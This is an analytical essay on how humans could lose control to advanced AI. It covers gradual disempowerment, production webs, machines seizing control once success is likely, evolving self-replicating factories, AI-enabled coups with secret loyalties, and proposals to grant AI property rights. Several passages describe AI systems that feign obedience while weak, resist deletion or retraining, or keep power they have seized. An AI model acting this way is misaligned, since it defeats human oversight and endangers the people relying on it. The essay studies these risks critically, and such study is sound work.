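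The second stage follows from the first only if machine-run firms compete for the scarce things that people need, most likely land and energy. Ownership matters too, because a family that owns wheat land gains when land prices rise. Kulveit and his colleagues doubt that ownership would protect people for long. They cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to the entrepreneurs. This is a fair warning about influence, but the aristocrats did not go hungry, so their history is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

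A government could tax the machine-run firms and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and his colleagues argue that this would only shift the problem to the relationship between citizens and the state. Citizens would depend on the state for their income, and they would lose the influence they had when their taxes funded it.

### Firms with no human customers

In 2023, the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described how an economy might stop serving people. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, companies face pressure to automate their operations and to deal with other fully automated companies, which close deals faster. Critch and Russell call the result a "production web". For example, a mine sells ore to a steelworks, the steelworks sells plate to a robot factory, and the robot factory sells diggers to the mine. Once this loop is complete, the firms in it need no human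 workers or customers, and they have no business reason to spare the water, air and farmland on which people live.

In 2024 Critch estimated a 50 percent chance that, after human-level AI arrives, people will gradually cede control in a way that leads to human extinction. He placed most of that risk in the 2030s. The estimate is one researcher's judgement, and no known data could confirm it.

The companies in the production web have owners, which complicates the scenario. Shareholders want dividends, and a loop of companies that sells nothing to people produces nothing its shareholders can consume. For the web to grow in a way that harms people, the owners must lose track of what their companies are doing, be content to reinvest everything, or no longer own the companies. Kulveit and his colleagues suggest that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. A legislature could forbid that,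 and would find it easier to do so before such firms became rich. The loop must also be self-sufficient, because otherwise the people who supply what it lacks could still bargain with it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a similar account, which it calls "erosion of control". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They stress speed. Once machines manage the leading firms, rival firms need machines just to follow what the leaders are doing, and each attempt to supervise the machines shows how far business has moved beyond human understanding. People lose the skills they would need to take over again. Control passes to the machines through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions".

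Hendrycks and his co-authors describe this sequence without testing it. They add that war creates a pressure that shoppers and company boards cannot resist on their own. A country might decide to pay more for food that people had grown and prepared. It would find it much harder to give up automated defences while its neighbour kept them, and an army that runs on AI needs factories, power stations and networks that can keep up with it.

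### Machines that seize control

The argument that machines would seize control starts from an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made widely known in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some things help a machine achieve nearly any goal. Extra money, energy and equipment let it do more, and being switched off or given a different goal would stop it from pursuing the original one. A machine built to deliver as much bread as possible would therefore have a reason to acquire more lorries and to stay switched on, even though nobody gave it either aim and it does not aim to rule.

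Such a machine would act on these reasons only if its chance of success were high enough. Suppose it can achieve 60 percent of its goal by obeying its owners, all of it by taking control, and none of it if it tries to take control and fails. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it achieves a fraction *p* of the goal on average, so the machine does better by trying only when *p* is above 0.6. While people's precautions hold *p* at 0.1, the machine does best to obey, and from the outside it looks just like a loyal machine. Better skills or wider access could later raise *p* past 0.6, and the machine would then try to take control even though its goal had not changed.

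Good conduct by a weak machine is therefore poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. The same arithmetic gives some reason for hope, because people can keep *p* low or make obedience worth more than 60 percent.

The argument applies to machines that plan far ahead and pursue one result above all others. A program that sets the gap between a mill's rollers makes no plans in which its own shutdown matters. This is why Drexler would build many bounded services, and why Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on limiting what a machine can reach. Having a reason to do something also does not mean doing it, just as most people could use more money but very few rob banks. Developers try to train machines to accept correction, and the argument does not show whether that training will still work in machines much more capable than today's.

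Hendrycks and colleagues describe two events to which some of these doubts would not apply. Someone might deliberately release a capable system with instructions to "survive and spread", so nobody would need to infer its aim. Or a developer might lose control of AI research that runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a program, each working at 100 times the speed of a human researcher. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and safeguards designed for one generation of machines would have to hold for machines several generations later. They think running such a process at full speed would probably lead to a loss of control. This is also a judgement, because nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.

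The NASA team thought that a machine could defeat a shutdown switch inside itself only if it could form new concepts, inspect itself, write its own programs and rebuild its own parts. The team left open whether those abilities would be enough.

### Selection among machines that copy themselves

Freitas and Gilbreath describe another way humans could lose control of machines, one that needs no long-term planning by anyone. Their lunar factories would work unsupervised for long periods and build offspring suited to new surroundings. The offspring would therefore differ from their parents and pass their programs on to their own copies. These are the conditions under which natural selection works on animals.

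Suppose one factory starts to concentrate on copying itself and neglects the work people gave it, and its copies inherit this behavior. They will build more copies than factories that also make useful goods, so after enough generations most factories will descend from that one.

Even a small advantage in growth rate is enough for machines that neglect people to outnumber those that serve them. Suppose two lines of machines start with one factory each. The first spends some of its time on work for people and doubles its factories every 12 months, while the second neglects that work and doubles every 10. After ten years, the first has doubled 10 times, to 1,024 factories, and the second 12 times, to 4,096, which is four times as many. That ratio doubles every five years, so after twenty years it is 16 to one, and the first line has about 6 percent of all the factories.

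A rare fault would take longer to spread. If the neglectful line began as one factory for every thousand dutiful ones, it would take about fifty years to catch up. Doubling every year for that long would mean growing about a quadrillionfold, so both lines would run out of metal and land long before then. They would then compete to replace worn-out factories, and the faster builder would still have an advantage. The calculation therefore predicts the direction of change more reliably than its timing.

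Selection could also shape how the machines treat one another. The NASA team expected it to favour machines that repair others built like themselves and dismantle the rest. Some machines might then gain by faking kinship to get repairs, and others by learning to detect the deception. Unrelated machines might also come to help each other if they lasted a long time, stayed in contact and depended on one another. Selection would be less likely to favour helping people, who are not built like the machines and would have little to offer in return if the machines could supply themselves.

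The team thought these ideas from biology might apply better to machines than to people. Critics of evolutionary explanations of human behaviour ask where in the genes selfishness is supposed to be. In a machine, it would be in the program, which an engineer can read and a parent machine can copy with changes.

### Would people notice and turn back?

The most developed criticism of the dependence route is *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), by Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. He accepts that Kulveit and his colleagues describe processes that could weaken human influence. But he argues that they include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the decline, so in their account society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition".

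Jedlička expects AI to divide societies between people whose living depends on it and people it has made worse off, and he expects the two groups to fight over it, perhaps violently. Workers have fought new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots that began in 1830. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that the change would be uniform, because the United States, China and the European Union have different laws and habits of government.

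People may react to the prospect of human-level AI well before it exists. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that is caused by the expectation of very advanced AI and changes how AI develops. If many people believe that machines will take over, their reaction could help prevent the takeover. He counts Butler among the writers who imagined a backlash strong enough to stop the machines.

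Jedlička's point about opposition is convincing, but it is harder to say that opposition would succeed. The labourers who broke threshing machines could go back to beating the grain by hand, as they had done a few years before, yet their protest had little lasting effect. People in a region that could no longer produce food by hand would be breaking the machines that fed them. Jedlička allows that a failed revolt may strengthen the order it attacked, that early choices can become very hard to reverse, and that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before any revolt. He also doesn't rule out an attempted takeover by machines.

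Kulveit and his colleagues anticipate the objection that people would notice and stop. They answer that each remedy relies on a system that is under the same pressure. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on lobbying and swaying public opinion. They also include a simplified model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything. If the economy followed that path, people would be most prosperous when resistance was easiest.

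Kulveit and his colleagues think people can still act. They propose tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make and how large a share of the economy AI accounts for. They would also require human oversight of critical decisions, tax income from AI and restrict what AI systems may own. Narayanan, who expects people to stay in charge, also wants laws against machine-run companies. The two sides disagree about how long such laws would last. Kulveit and his colleagues regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because firms will work harder to escape a rule the more money it costs them, and because countries that keep the rules may fall behind those that don't.

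That last point is weaker for food than for weapons. As is true today, a country can feed itself without having the world's most productive farms, provided it can defend itself and afford the extra cost. Several countries already pay their farmers to produce food that they could import for less. A government could likewise keep some farms and mills under human control. Whether it did so would depend on how much its voters feared dependence on machines while things were going well.

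### Do designed machines have to evolve?

Selection depends on inherited differences, which engineers can try to remove with encrypted blueprints or a broadcast design. The NASA team suggested machines that stop reproducing when they become crowded, and "predator" machines that dismantle surplus ones, though someone would also have to control the predators.

These precautions do little against deliberate changes, which both owners and machines can make. Suppose the owners of a hundred factories replace their dutiful models with a rival's faster but neglectful ones. The neglectful design spreads even if every factory copies its blueprint perfectly, because owners choose it. Competition between firms can therefore have the same effect as mutation and selection on machines that never vary by themselves.

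Selection can work in people's favour as well. Farmers have bred cattle for docility over thousands of years by deciding which animals reproduce. If people order the new machines, they will tend to reorder the ones that served them well, so useful machines will displace useless ones. Freitas and Gilbreath thought it nearly impossible to guarantee that an intelligent self-replicating machine would behave well. Yet they expected that people could teach such machines right from wrong, and that the machines would probably keep to a moral standard more faithfully than people do.

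The breeder's advantage lasts only while the breeder chooses which animals reproduce. A region gives up the equivalent choice if it lets its machines decide how many harvesters to build and which design to use, no matter how well it has encrypted the blueprints.

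## The view that a few people rule through the machines

If the machines always accept correction, keep to their design and do exactly what the person in command tells them, most of the dangers of dependence and seizure disappear. Who controls society then depends on who gives the machines their orders.

Kaczynski wrote in paragraph 174 of his manifesto that if people kept control of the machines, the average man might control his own car or personal computer, but large systems would be "in the hands of a tiny elite". He thought this was already true in 1995, but expected better techniques to give the elite more control over the mass of people, who would become "superfluous, a useless burden on the system" once nobody needed their work. A ruthless elite might kill them. A humane one might lower the birth rate until they died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might keep everyone fed,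 healthy and busy with hobbies, and treat anyone who was still unhappy.

Even in the kindest version, other people have no say in which elite rules them. But Kaczynski does not explain in this paragraph why control of large systems must fall to so few people. Millions of people own shares in electricity companies, for example, and millions more vote for the governments that regulate them.

### Rule by water

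Karl Wittfogel, a German-born historian, argued in *Oriental Despotism* (1957) that farmers in dry river valleys could feed a large population only with big canals and dikes. These works needed thousands of labourers and a single plan, so a central bureaucracy organised them, and in his account its officials came to control the rest of society too. He had Egypt, Mesopotamia, India and China in mind. A former communist, he also saw the Soviet state as a modern relative of these empires.

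The main objection from historians and archaeologists is that Wittfogel had cause and effect the wrong way round, and that strong states made the great waterworks possible. Surveys of southern Mesopotamia by the archaeologist Robert McCormick Adams indicated that local communities dug and ran small canals long before kings built large ones. Farmers have also managed complicated irrigation without a despot. On Bali, associations called subaks share out water among the rice terraces, and in Valencia a court of farmers has settled disputes over water for centuries.

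Controlling a vital function does not automatically make someone a ruler. It depends largely on whether the people who use the function can run it themselves on a small scale. A village could own a robotic greenhouse, but probably not a computer chip factory.

Wittfogel's officials also had a weakness that the owners of human-level machines would not share. They could tax, draft and beat peasants, but they needed peasants to dig the canals and grow the grain.

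### Why the powerful invest in people

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) rests on the claim that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons. The first is that people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees. Technology companies, for example, will even do their engineers' laundry to keep them, because engineers are scarce. The second is that people can threaten the position of those in power, by voting or by revolt.

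The "intelligence curse" is what happens when AI removes these reasons. Drago and Laine take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to serve their citizens badly, though they acknowledge exceptions. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because it will not run out and because an oil state still needs human soldiers and clerks. They see a warning sign in governments coming to depend mainly on taxes from AI companies and a few other large firms, because such governments would have less to gain from keeping everyone else productive. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country.

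Drago and Laine expect "pyramid replacement" inside companies. A firm first hires fewer juniors, then lays some off, then does without middle managers, until only the top executives are left. Some boards might replace the executives too. Their account covers large office-based firms. They expect robots to arrive later, so a grain merchant's office would empty before a flour mill did. Each round of cuts leaves fewer people who could refuse an instruction from the top, even if nobody is seeking power and the board only wants to save on wages.

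Drago and Laine also argue that owners could gain from an economy without ordinary customers. States want territory, and the very rich have projects of their own, such as settling Mars. All of them want to protect what they have, and protection can use almost any amount of land, energy and machinery. A closed loop of automated firms could therefore serve a handful of owners very well without selling basic goods such as bread.

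Revolt is the other source of bargaining power. Drago and Laine expect it to weaken, because AI could help a state detect conspiracies early and cheap armed drones could defeat a crowd. They draw on work by McInnes and colleagues about the politics of ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small class of chariot warriors could dominate the battlefield. Power spread more widely once armies used iron, which was common enough to arm large numbers of infantry. On this account, the price of the machines matters a great deal, because drones as cheap as bicycles could arm ordinary people as well as rulers, unless the maker can switch the drones off.

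The argument establishes an incentive, but Drago and Laine agree that incentives do not determine everything, because cultures and institutions are slow to change. Governments today pay for the care of people who will never work again, but many of those people vote, so their treatment does not show what a government would do for people with neither work nor influence.

### A coup without soldiers

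Power could also change hands in days, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, associated with the research organisation Forethought, explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone seizing a state has always needed soldiers to occupy the buildings and officials to keep the country running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines that replaced soldiers and officials would refuse only if their makers had trained them to.

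Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- A leader could fill the army and civil service with machines that are openly loyal to him personally.
- Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty. If those systems help to train their successors, they could pass it on, and an army might buy it years later without knowing.
- A small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

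Secret loyalty would be particularly hard to detect in a food system. The machines running the mills in the bread region could work well and pass every inspection for twenty years, until the person they were loyal to gave an order.

Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the page for an interview with Davidson, puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years at 10 percent. There are no past cases from which to calculate such a number, so it mainly reflects how seriously he takes the danger.

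Hadshar thinks a coup may not be necessary. Qureshi, introducing an interview with her, reports her fear that an elite with very capable AI could get around elections, courts, public pressure and strikes, though all of these might formally continue. In the bread region, parliament would still pass its food law every year, but the owners of the machines would decide how much of it to follow.

The most recent addition to the argument came in 2026, after Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a model makes some kinds of coup more plausible because fewer people are needed to cause targeted disruption. That is reasonable, but causing disruption is easier than governing, and a group that blacked out a city would still need people or machines to run it.

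### Refusal, dispersal and bans

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and let independent outsiders test whether they refuse. Auditors should have access to training data and code so they can check the systems for secret loyalties. Companies should guard their systems against tampering and share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has exclusive access. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, and no single person should command enough of it to stage a coup. Countries should also avoid putting their AI development into one central project.

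If machines are built to refuse orders that would aid a coup, somebody still has to define a coup, and a machine that may refuse its lawful government is no longer simply obedient. A mill controller, for example, might have instructions to reject any order to withhold bread from a district because of how it voted. It would need some way to distinguish that order from wartime rationing.

Drago and Laine propose measures to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI and democratize institutions. To avert catastrophes, they want government-backed programmes for defences such as better cybersecurity, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and research on alignment. They think these programmes would also protect liberty, because a frightened public might otherwise accept a central authority over all AI. To diffuse AI, they would build tools that make people more productive and, later, systems that are each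 under one user's control. To democratize institutions, they propose campaign finance reform, stronger anti-corruption laws, and faster courts and legislatures, since an executive equipped with AI could otherwise act before either could respond. If many people can no longer earn a living, a public fund could own part of the automated companies and pay out a share of the income.

They would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on boards and serving as top executives. This would keep ownership with humans but would not limit how few people hold it, so one person could still own every mill in the region.

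Spreading ownership is therefore the more important part of the plan, and it takes time. Drago and Laine admit that keeping people economically useful is a temporary fix, meant to let them acquire property and skills before machines overtake them. In April 2025 they noted that AI would take almost seven years to handle month-long software tasks with 80 percent success, based on a METR measure that was then doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time for METR's 80 percent measure at 4.2 months. At that pace, it would take a little over four years instead of seven.

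Both sets of proposals seek to avoid a single centre of command, but safety can be a reason to concentrate control. A company that keeps a dangerous model to itself protects the public from hackers but also gives a few people exclusive access. Drago was still discussing this tension in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025). By then he had co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, to put a privacy-preserving approach to AI into practice.

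### Harvesters in Chechnya and satellites over Crimea

People can already command vital equipment from far away, and two events in the war in Ukraine show how this affects the four kinds of control.

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops in occupied Melitopol emptied a John Deere dealership. CNN reported that they took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million, including combine harvesters, and sent some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The dealer's staff could track the machines by GPS. When the people who now had the harvesters tried to use them, they found that the machines had been locked remotely. The reports did not make clear whether the dealer or the manufacturer had sent the command. A contact of the dealer suspected that the thieves were trying to bypass the lock, and said they could still sell the machines for parts.

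The other case concerns Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Ukraine's army came to depend on it within months of the invasion. In September 2022, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided through Starlink, towards the Russian fleet in Crimea, but the drones lost their connection near the coast. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had ordered the coverage switched off. He later corrected this, saying that coverage there had not been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In July 2025, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the order, that Musk had ordered coverage cut over parts of the front during a Ukrainian advance in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

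| Kind of control | Farm machines, 2022 | Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The people who took them, until the lock; then nobody | SpaceX ran the satellites; Ukrainian soldiers used the terminals |
| Ownership | The Ukrainian dealer | SpaceX owned the satellites; the army and donors owned many of the terminals |
| Legal authority | Ukraine in law, though Russian troops held the town | The United States over SpaceX; Ukraine over use on its own territory |
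| Power to stop it | Whoever could send the locking command | SpaceX, and in practice Musk |

In Melitopol the remote lock helped the lawful owner against thieves, and few outside Russia would object. But a manufacturer could use the same lock against a farmer who is behind on his payments, or a foreign government could order the manufacturer to lock every harvester in the farmer's country. The damage would depend heavily on the season, because a farmer who hardly needs his combine in February could lose his crop if it were locked in July.

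Starlink is the more troubling case. A private citizen of another country, rather than either government, made a decision that affected a military operation. He could also bear the result easily, since his own food and power did not depend on Ukraine's army. Still, he did not rule Ukraine, because he could withhold a service but could not appoint its ministers or make its soldiers fight. Whoever controls one vital function can block whatever depends on it, but ruling through machines would require control of several such functions, and probably of the police as well.

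None of this required intelligent machines. The locks and the coverage map were ordinary software, and each decision already involved only a few people.

### Who owns a machine's offspring

Unlike a harvester, a self-replicating factory can copy itself, so someone who owned one could come to own an economy. The terms of a lease would therefore matter more than its price. Freitas and Gilbreath raised this problem when they asked who should keep the copies a leased machine makes.

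Suppose the bread region leases one self-copying factory from a foreign company, and the number of factories doubles every year. After ten years there are 1,024. If the company owns the copies, it has 1,024 factories made of the region's metal and standing on the region's land. If the region owns them, the company has created 1,023 competitors by renting out one machine. Neither side could accept the other's terms without some limit or a large payment.

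The English Court of Appeal decided a similar dispute about sheep in *Tucker v Farm and General Investment Trust* (1966). A farmer held ewes on hire purchase, and the court ruled that their lambs were his, although the ewes still belonged to the finance company. By that rule, the region would keep any factories that the original ones built, unless a contract said otherwise.

Patent law, however, can limit what people do with things they own. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), an Indiana farmer had bought soybeans from a grain elevator and planted them to grow more beans with Monsanto's patented resistance to weedkiller. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that he could eat or resell the beans he bought, but could not use them to grow more of the patented beans without permission. Similarly, a region might own every factory on its soil and still need a foreign company's permission to build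 another.

The NASA team suggested a physical alternative to legal controls, in which the seller keeps the fertile machines at home and sells only infertile ones, which do useful work but cannot reproduce. Seed companies have tried similar methods. Hybrid maize does not breed true, so farmers buy new seed each year. In the 1990s, researchers patented a way to make plants produce sterile seed, but after public protests Monsanto promised in 1999 not to commercialise it.

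Making machines infertile limits runaway replication, but it also makes the buyer dependent on the seller. Suppose the region needs 1,000 harvesters, each lasting ten years, and buys 100 new ones a year. If the seller cuts it off, it has 900 after one year and 500 after five. A cutoff takes effect much more slowly than a remote lock, and a capable government could use the time to find another supplier. If there is none, it will have to accept the seller's terms well before the tenth year.

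The "vitamin" and broadcast designs are meant to safeguard against machines taking over, but they could also leave one company in charge of everybody's harvest.

### Rivals, parliaments and disloyal machines

A single owner can dictate terms more easily than one of several. If five companies each supply a fifth of the region's bread and one of them stops, the other four can make up the loss by baking 25 percent more. If two companies each supply half and one stops, the other must double its output. A government could therefore keep a good deal of its freedom by insisting on several suppliers with spare capacity, much as Davidson and his co-authors recommend for armies.

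However, the five companies must actually be independent. If all of them lease machines from the same manufacturer, one command can stop all five. Competing owners of machines may also share interests that conflict with everyone else's. They might fight over markets and still unite against a tax that would feed the unemployed. Similarly, the English barons who forced King John to accept limits on his power in 1215 did little for their serfs.

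States can also expropriate. A parliament could make the mills public property in an afternoon, but the mills might not run afterwards. When Iran nationalised its British-owned oil industry in 1951, the British technicians left, Britain organised a boycott, and oil exports almost stopped. Two years later, a coup backed by Britain and the United States removed the prime minister. Iran could survive a long loss of oil income, but the bread region could not wait two years for flour. To make expropriation a credible threat, its parliament would have to secure the control codes, the designs and the means of repair in advance, perhaps as a condition of licensing the mills. Even then, officials would replace the owners and command machines that do not refuse orders.

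The owners' position may be less secure than it looks. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the report by Davidson and his co-authors, argues that anyone who stages such a coup has to trust the AI to carry it out. They cannot easily use people to control the AI, because they are trying to do without people. If the systems have aims of their own, they have an unusually good opportunity to keep the power they have just seized. The commenter therefore thinks a human takeover would do less to prevent a machine takeover than one might expect.

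Kaczynski treated rule by an elite and rule by machines as alternatives, but the first could lead to the second. An owner of ten thousand mills would soon be approving plans he had no time to check, so he too is vulnerable to gradual disempowerment. A ruler worried about this would keep some people in the army and the control rooms to watch the machines, and those people could refuse his orders.

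## Proposals to share control with machines or hand it to them

People who doubt that human-level machines will stay obedient could make a deal with them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that advanced AI systems be allowed to own property, make contracts and sue those who damage them. These rights are meant to keep people safe, whether or not the machines feel anything. Other writers would go further and let machines govern, either because they think machines would do it better or because they see them as humanity's rightful heirs.

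### Why each side might strike first

Salib and Goldstein consider machines that are about as capable as people, can foresee what others will do, and have goals that partly conflict with ours. Under present law, such a machine is its maker's property. If it shares 40 percent of the maker's goals and a replacement would share 80 percent, the maker will want to delete or retrain it. The machine then has the reason to resist that Bostrom described. Because the police and the army would take the maker's side, it also has a reason to act against people in general.

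They model this as a game between two players, people and machines. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other for good. The numbers are in arbitrary units of value, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave machines alone |
|---|---|---|
| Machines attack | 1,000 each | Machines 5,000, people 0 |
| Machines leave people alone | Machines 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

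If people expect the machines to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If they expect peace, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the machines. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

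The result depends on how much a surprise attack is worth. If it were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do better not to attack as long as the other stayed peaceful. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that milder games are possible and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the machines with punishment would not help, since a machine that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, it leaves obedient machines with 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get from a revolt, and the people who exploit them with 3,500. But if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such right can work. The machines need at least 1,000 to stay obedient, which leaves people with at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the machines alone. People would also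 lose something every day by honoring the right, so machines would expect them to withdraw it.

### How trade is meant to change the game

The right to make contracts differs from a right not to be deleted because both sides gain when they use it. The argument has four steps:

1. Without courts, a buyer and a seller face a small prisoner's dilemma of their own. Whoever cheats an honest partner gets 5 and the partner gets 0, so neither risks a deal and each stays at 1.
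2. If a court can make a cheat pay, cheating brings only 2 and an honest deal brings 3. Both now prefer to deal honestly.
3. People and machines can't simply sign a contract not to attack each other, because after an attack there may be no court left. They can sign ordinary contracts, such as computing time in return for the design of a vaccine.
4. They can repeat those deals, while an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 deals at 3 each, both sides have 5,001, more than a surprise attack would have brought.

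Property rights let a machine keep what it earns. The right to sue stops people from extracting better terms by threatening to wreck it.

Attacking remains reasonable for anyone who expects to be attacked. Salib and Goldstein therefore see the law partly as a signal that people intend to trade. They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. That evidence is encouraging, but it comes from groups of people who could each produce things the others wanted.

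The two authors' arithmetic assumes that later deals count as much as earlier ones. They say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more deals were needed. With their own numbers, that is true only of very patient players, for whom deals lose less than 0.06 percent of their value from one to the next. If the loss is 0.1 percent, even an endless series of deals adds up to only 3,000, which is less than the gain from an attack. A small chance, at each deal, that the machines will outgrow any need to trade has the same effect. The condition might be easy to meet with billions of small deals, but it isn't guaranteed.

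Peace could also leave people with very little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40 percent from fighting and will reject any settlement that offers less. If the machines instead have a 95 percent chance of winning, they can expect 76 percent from a war and people only 4 percent, so people would do better to accept a settlement that gives them 5 percent than to fight.

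Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. Machines might have to disclose how they use their computing power, and might lose money or the right to trade if they bought weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would not give machines a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep secrets from regulators, and they take no firm position on whether machines should vote. They concede that none of this would restrain a machine that could defeat people with little loss to itself, and in that case they expect people to die regardless.

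The proposal to give AI systems property rights conflicts with the limits on AI ownership that Narayanan, Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine support. Utah's legislature took a similar position to theirs in 2024, when it forbade the state's public bodies to recognise an AI system as a legal person. The two sides fear different dangers. Property rights may make a violent revolt less likely but gradual disempowerment more likely, since they allow machines to accumulate wealth peacefully. Which danger is greater depends on whether machines with conflicting goals would be prepared to fight, which is still unknown.

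### Shared law and taxed companies

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) made a simpler case for living with machines under law. He reported that most of his students wanted weak, stupid robots that people could easily kill, while a group of experts he met that week would accept powerful robots but insisted that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. He argued that someone forced to emigrate would look for a country with cheap goods, useful work and little crime, and would be unlikely to consult a survey of its people's values. If machines get what they want by trading under a law that both sides accept, he wrote, "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want".

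In a second post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he suggested that fear of strangers dates from a time when people could keep the peace only with those they knew. Trade, contracts and treaties have since let very different people live side by side.

According to Hanson, people and machines can be productive partners while they are about equally able. Once machines are far more able, people will be like pensioners who have moved to a rich foreign country, with little to sell and a need for their neighbours to respect their savings. He thinks people could have a long and prosperous future if the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects people. Robbing people would then weaken a law that the machines also rely on.

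The weak point is the assumption that people and machines would live under the same law. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. The Cherokee also had treaties with the United States and a written constitution. Federal troops still drove them out six years later, and thousands died. Meanwhile, American settlers went on enforcing contracts against one another. Strong parties can keep a law among themselves and break it towards a weaker group if everyone can tell who belongs to which group, and machines could easily tell people from machines.

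One commenter on Hanson's post asked what would happen if the machines wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that any such law must prevent the concentration of power. Another pointed out that engineers able to build machines that value the law could give them other values too. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* calls for a political movement to regulate the machines' motives, and warns that intelligent machines could end the rough equality of intelligence among members of society. Laws that prevent the concentration of power are compatible with regulating motives, and a population that couldn't defend itself would be wise to want both.

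Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also relied on law, but on law that people make and machines obey. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines to begin rivalling human intelligence by 2050. He predicted that companies would have no human staff and that people would control them through elected governments, which would write their rules and tax their profits. "We'll levy a tax on corporations," he told *Wired* in 1995, according to Elon University's collection of predictions, and everyone would receive the money as a lifelong pension. In the same interview he called crafting the machines and the corporate laws to control them "the most important thing humanity ever does".

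The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Robots are owned owners are taxed* (2016), calls it "insane" to tax or blame robots themselves, because people build them, and the robots that affect the economy belong to the rich. She would tax the owners. That works as long as the machines have owners, but under the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, some machines would in effect own themselves, and governments would have to tax them directly or forgo the revenue.

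Moravec's plan gives people legal authority and an income but almost no part in running the companies. It works only as long as the companies obey parliament, either because engineers designed them to or because somebody can force them to. He doubted the arrangement would be dignified. The Futurist (1999) reports his suggestion that robots might surpass people so far that we would live like pets or animals in a nature preserve.

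### A bargain over bread

Suppose the machines that farm the bread region's 21,000 hectares of wheat have the right to own property and make contracts. If their only goal is to feed people, nobody has to bargain with them. If they have other goals, they will want computing power and electricity to pursue them, and a guarantee that nobody will delete or retrain them. People can offer all of these at first, because they own the chips and the power stations and write the laws.

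People can sell each power station to the machines only once. Salib and Goldstein accept that this kind of trade ends when the machines have bought what they want, and that lasting peace then depends on whether human work is still worth buying. They think it might be, because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant to do her tax return even if she could do it faster herself, because she earns more by spending that time on legal work. Likewise, a machine that cared only about discovering prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing time to look for primes.

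Some invented prices show when this works. Suppose a machine needs one hour of chip time and 2 kilowatt-hours of electricity to repair a flour mill. A person needs a whole day, and feeding and housing that person takes 30 kilowatt-hours and a minute of chip time. If an hour of chip time costs 100 credits and a kilowatt-hour costs one, the repair costs 102 credits if the machine does it and about 32 if a person does, so the machine hires the person. If chips become plentiful and an hour falls to one credit, the machine does the job itself for 3 credits, because a person would still cost about 30.

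The danger to people depends on which resource is scarce. People can live without AI chips but not without energy. Salib and Goldstein write that machines short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that very capable machines might end the shortage, for example by developing fusion power.

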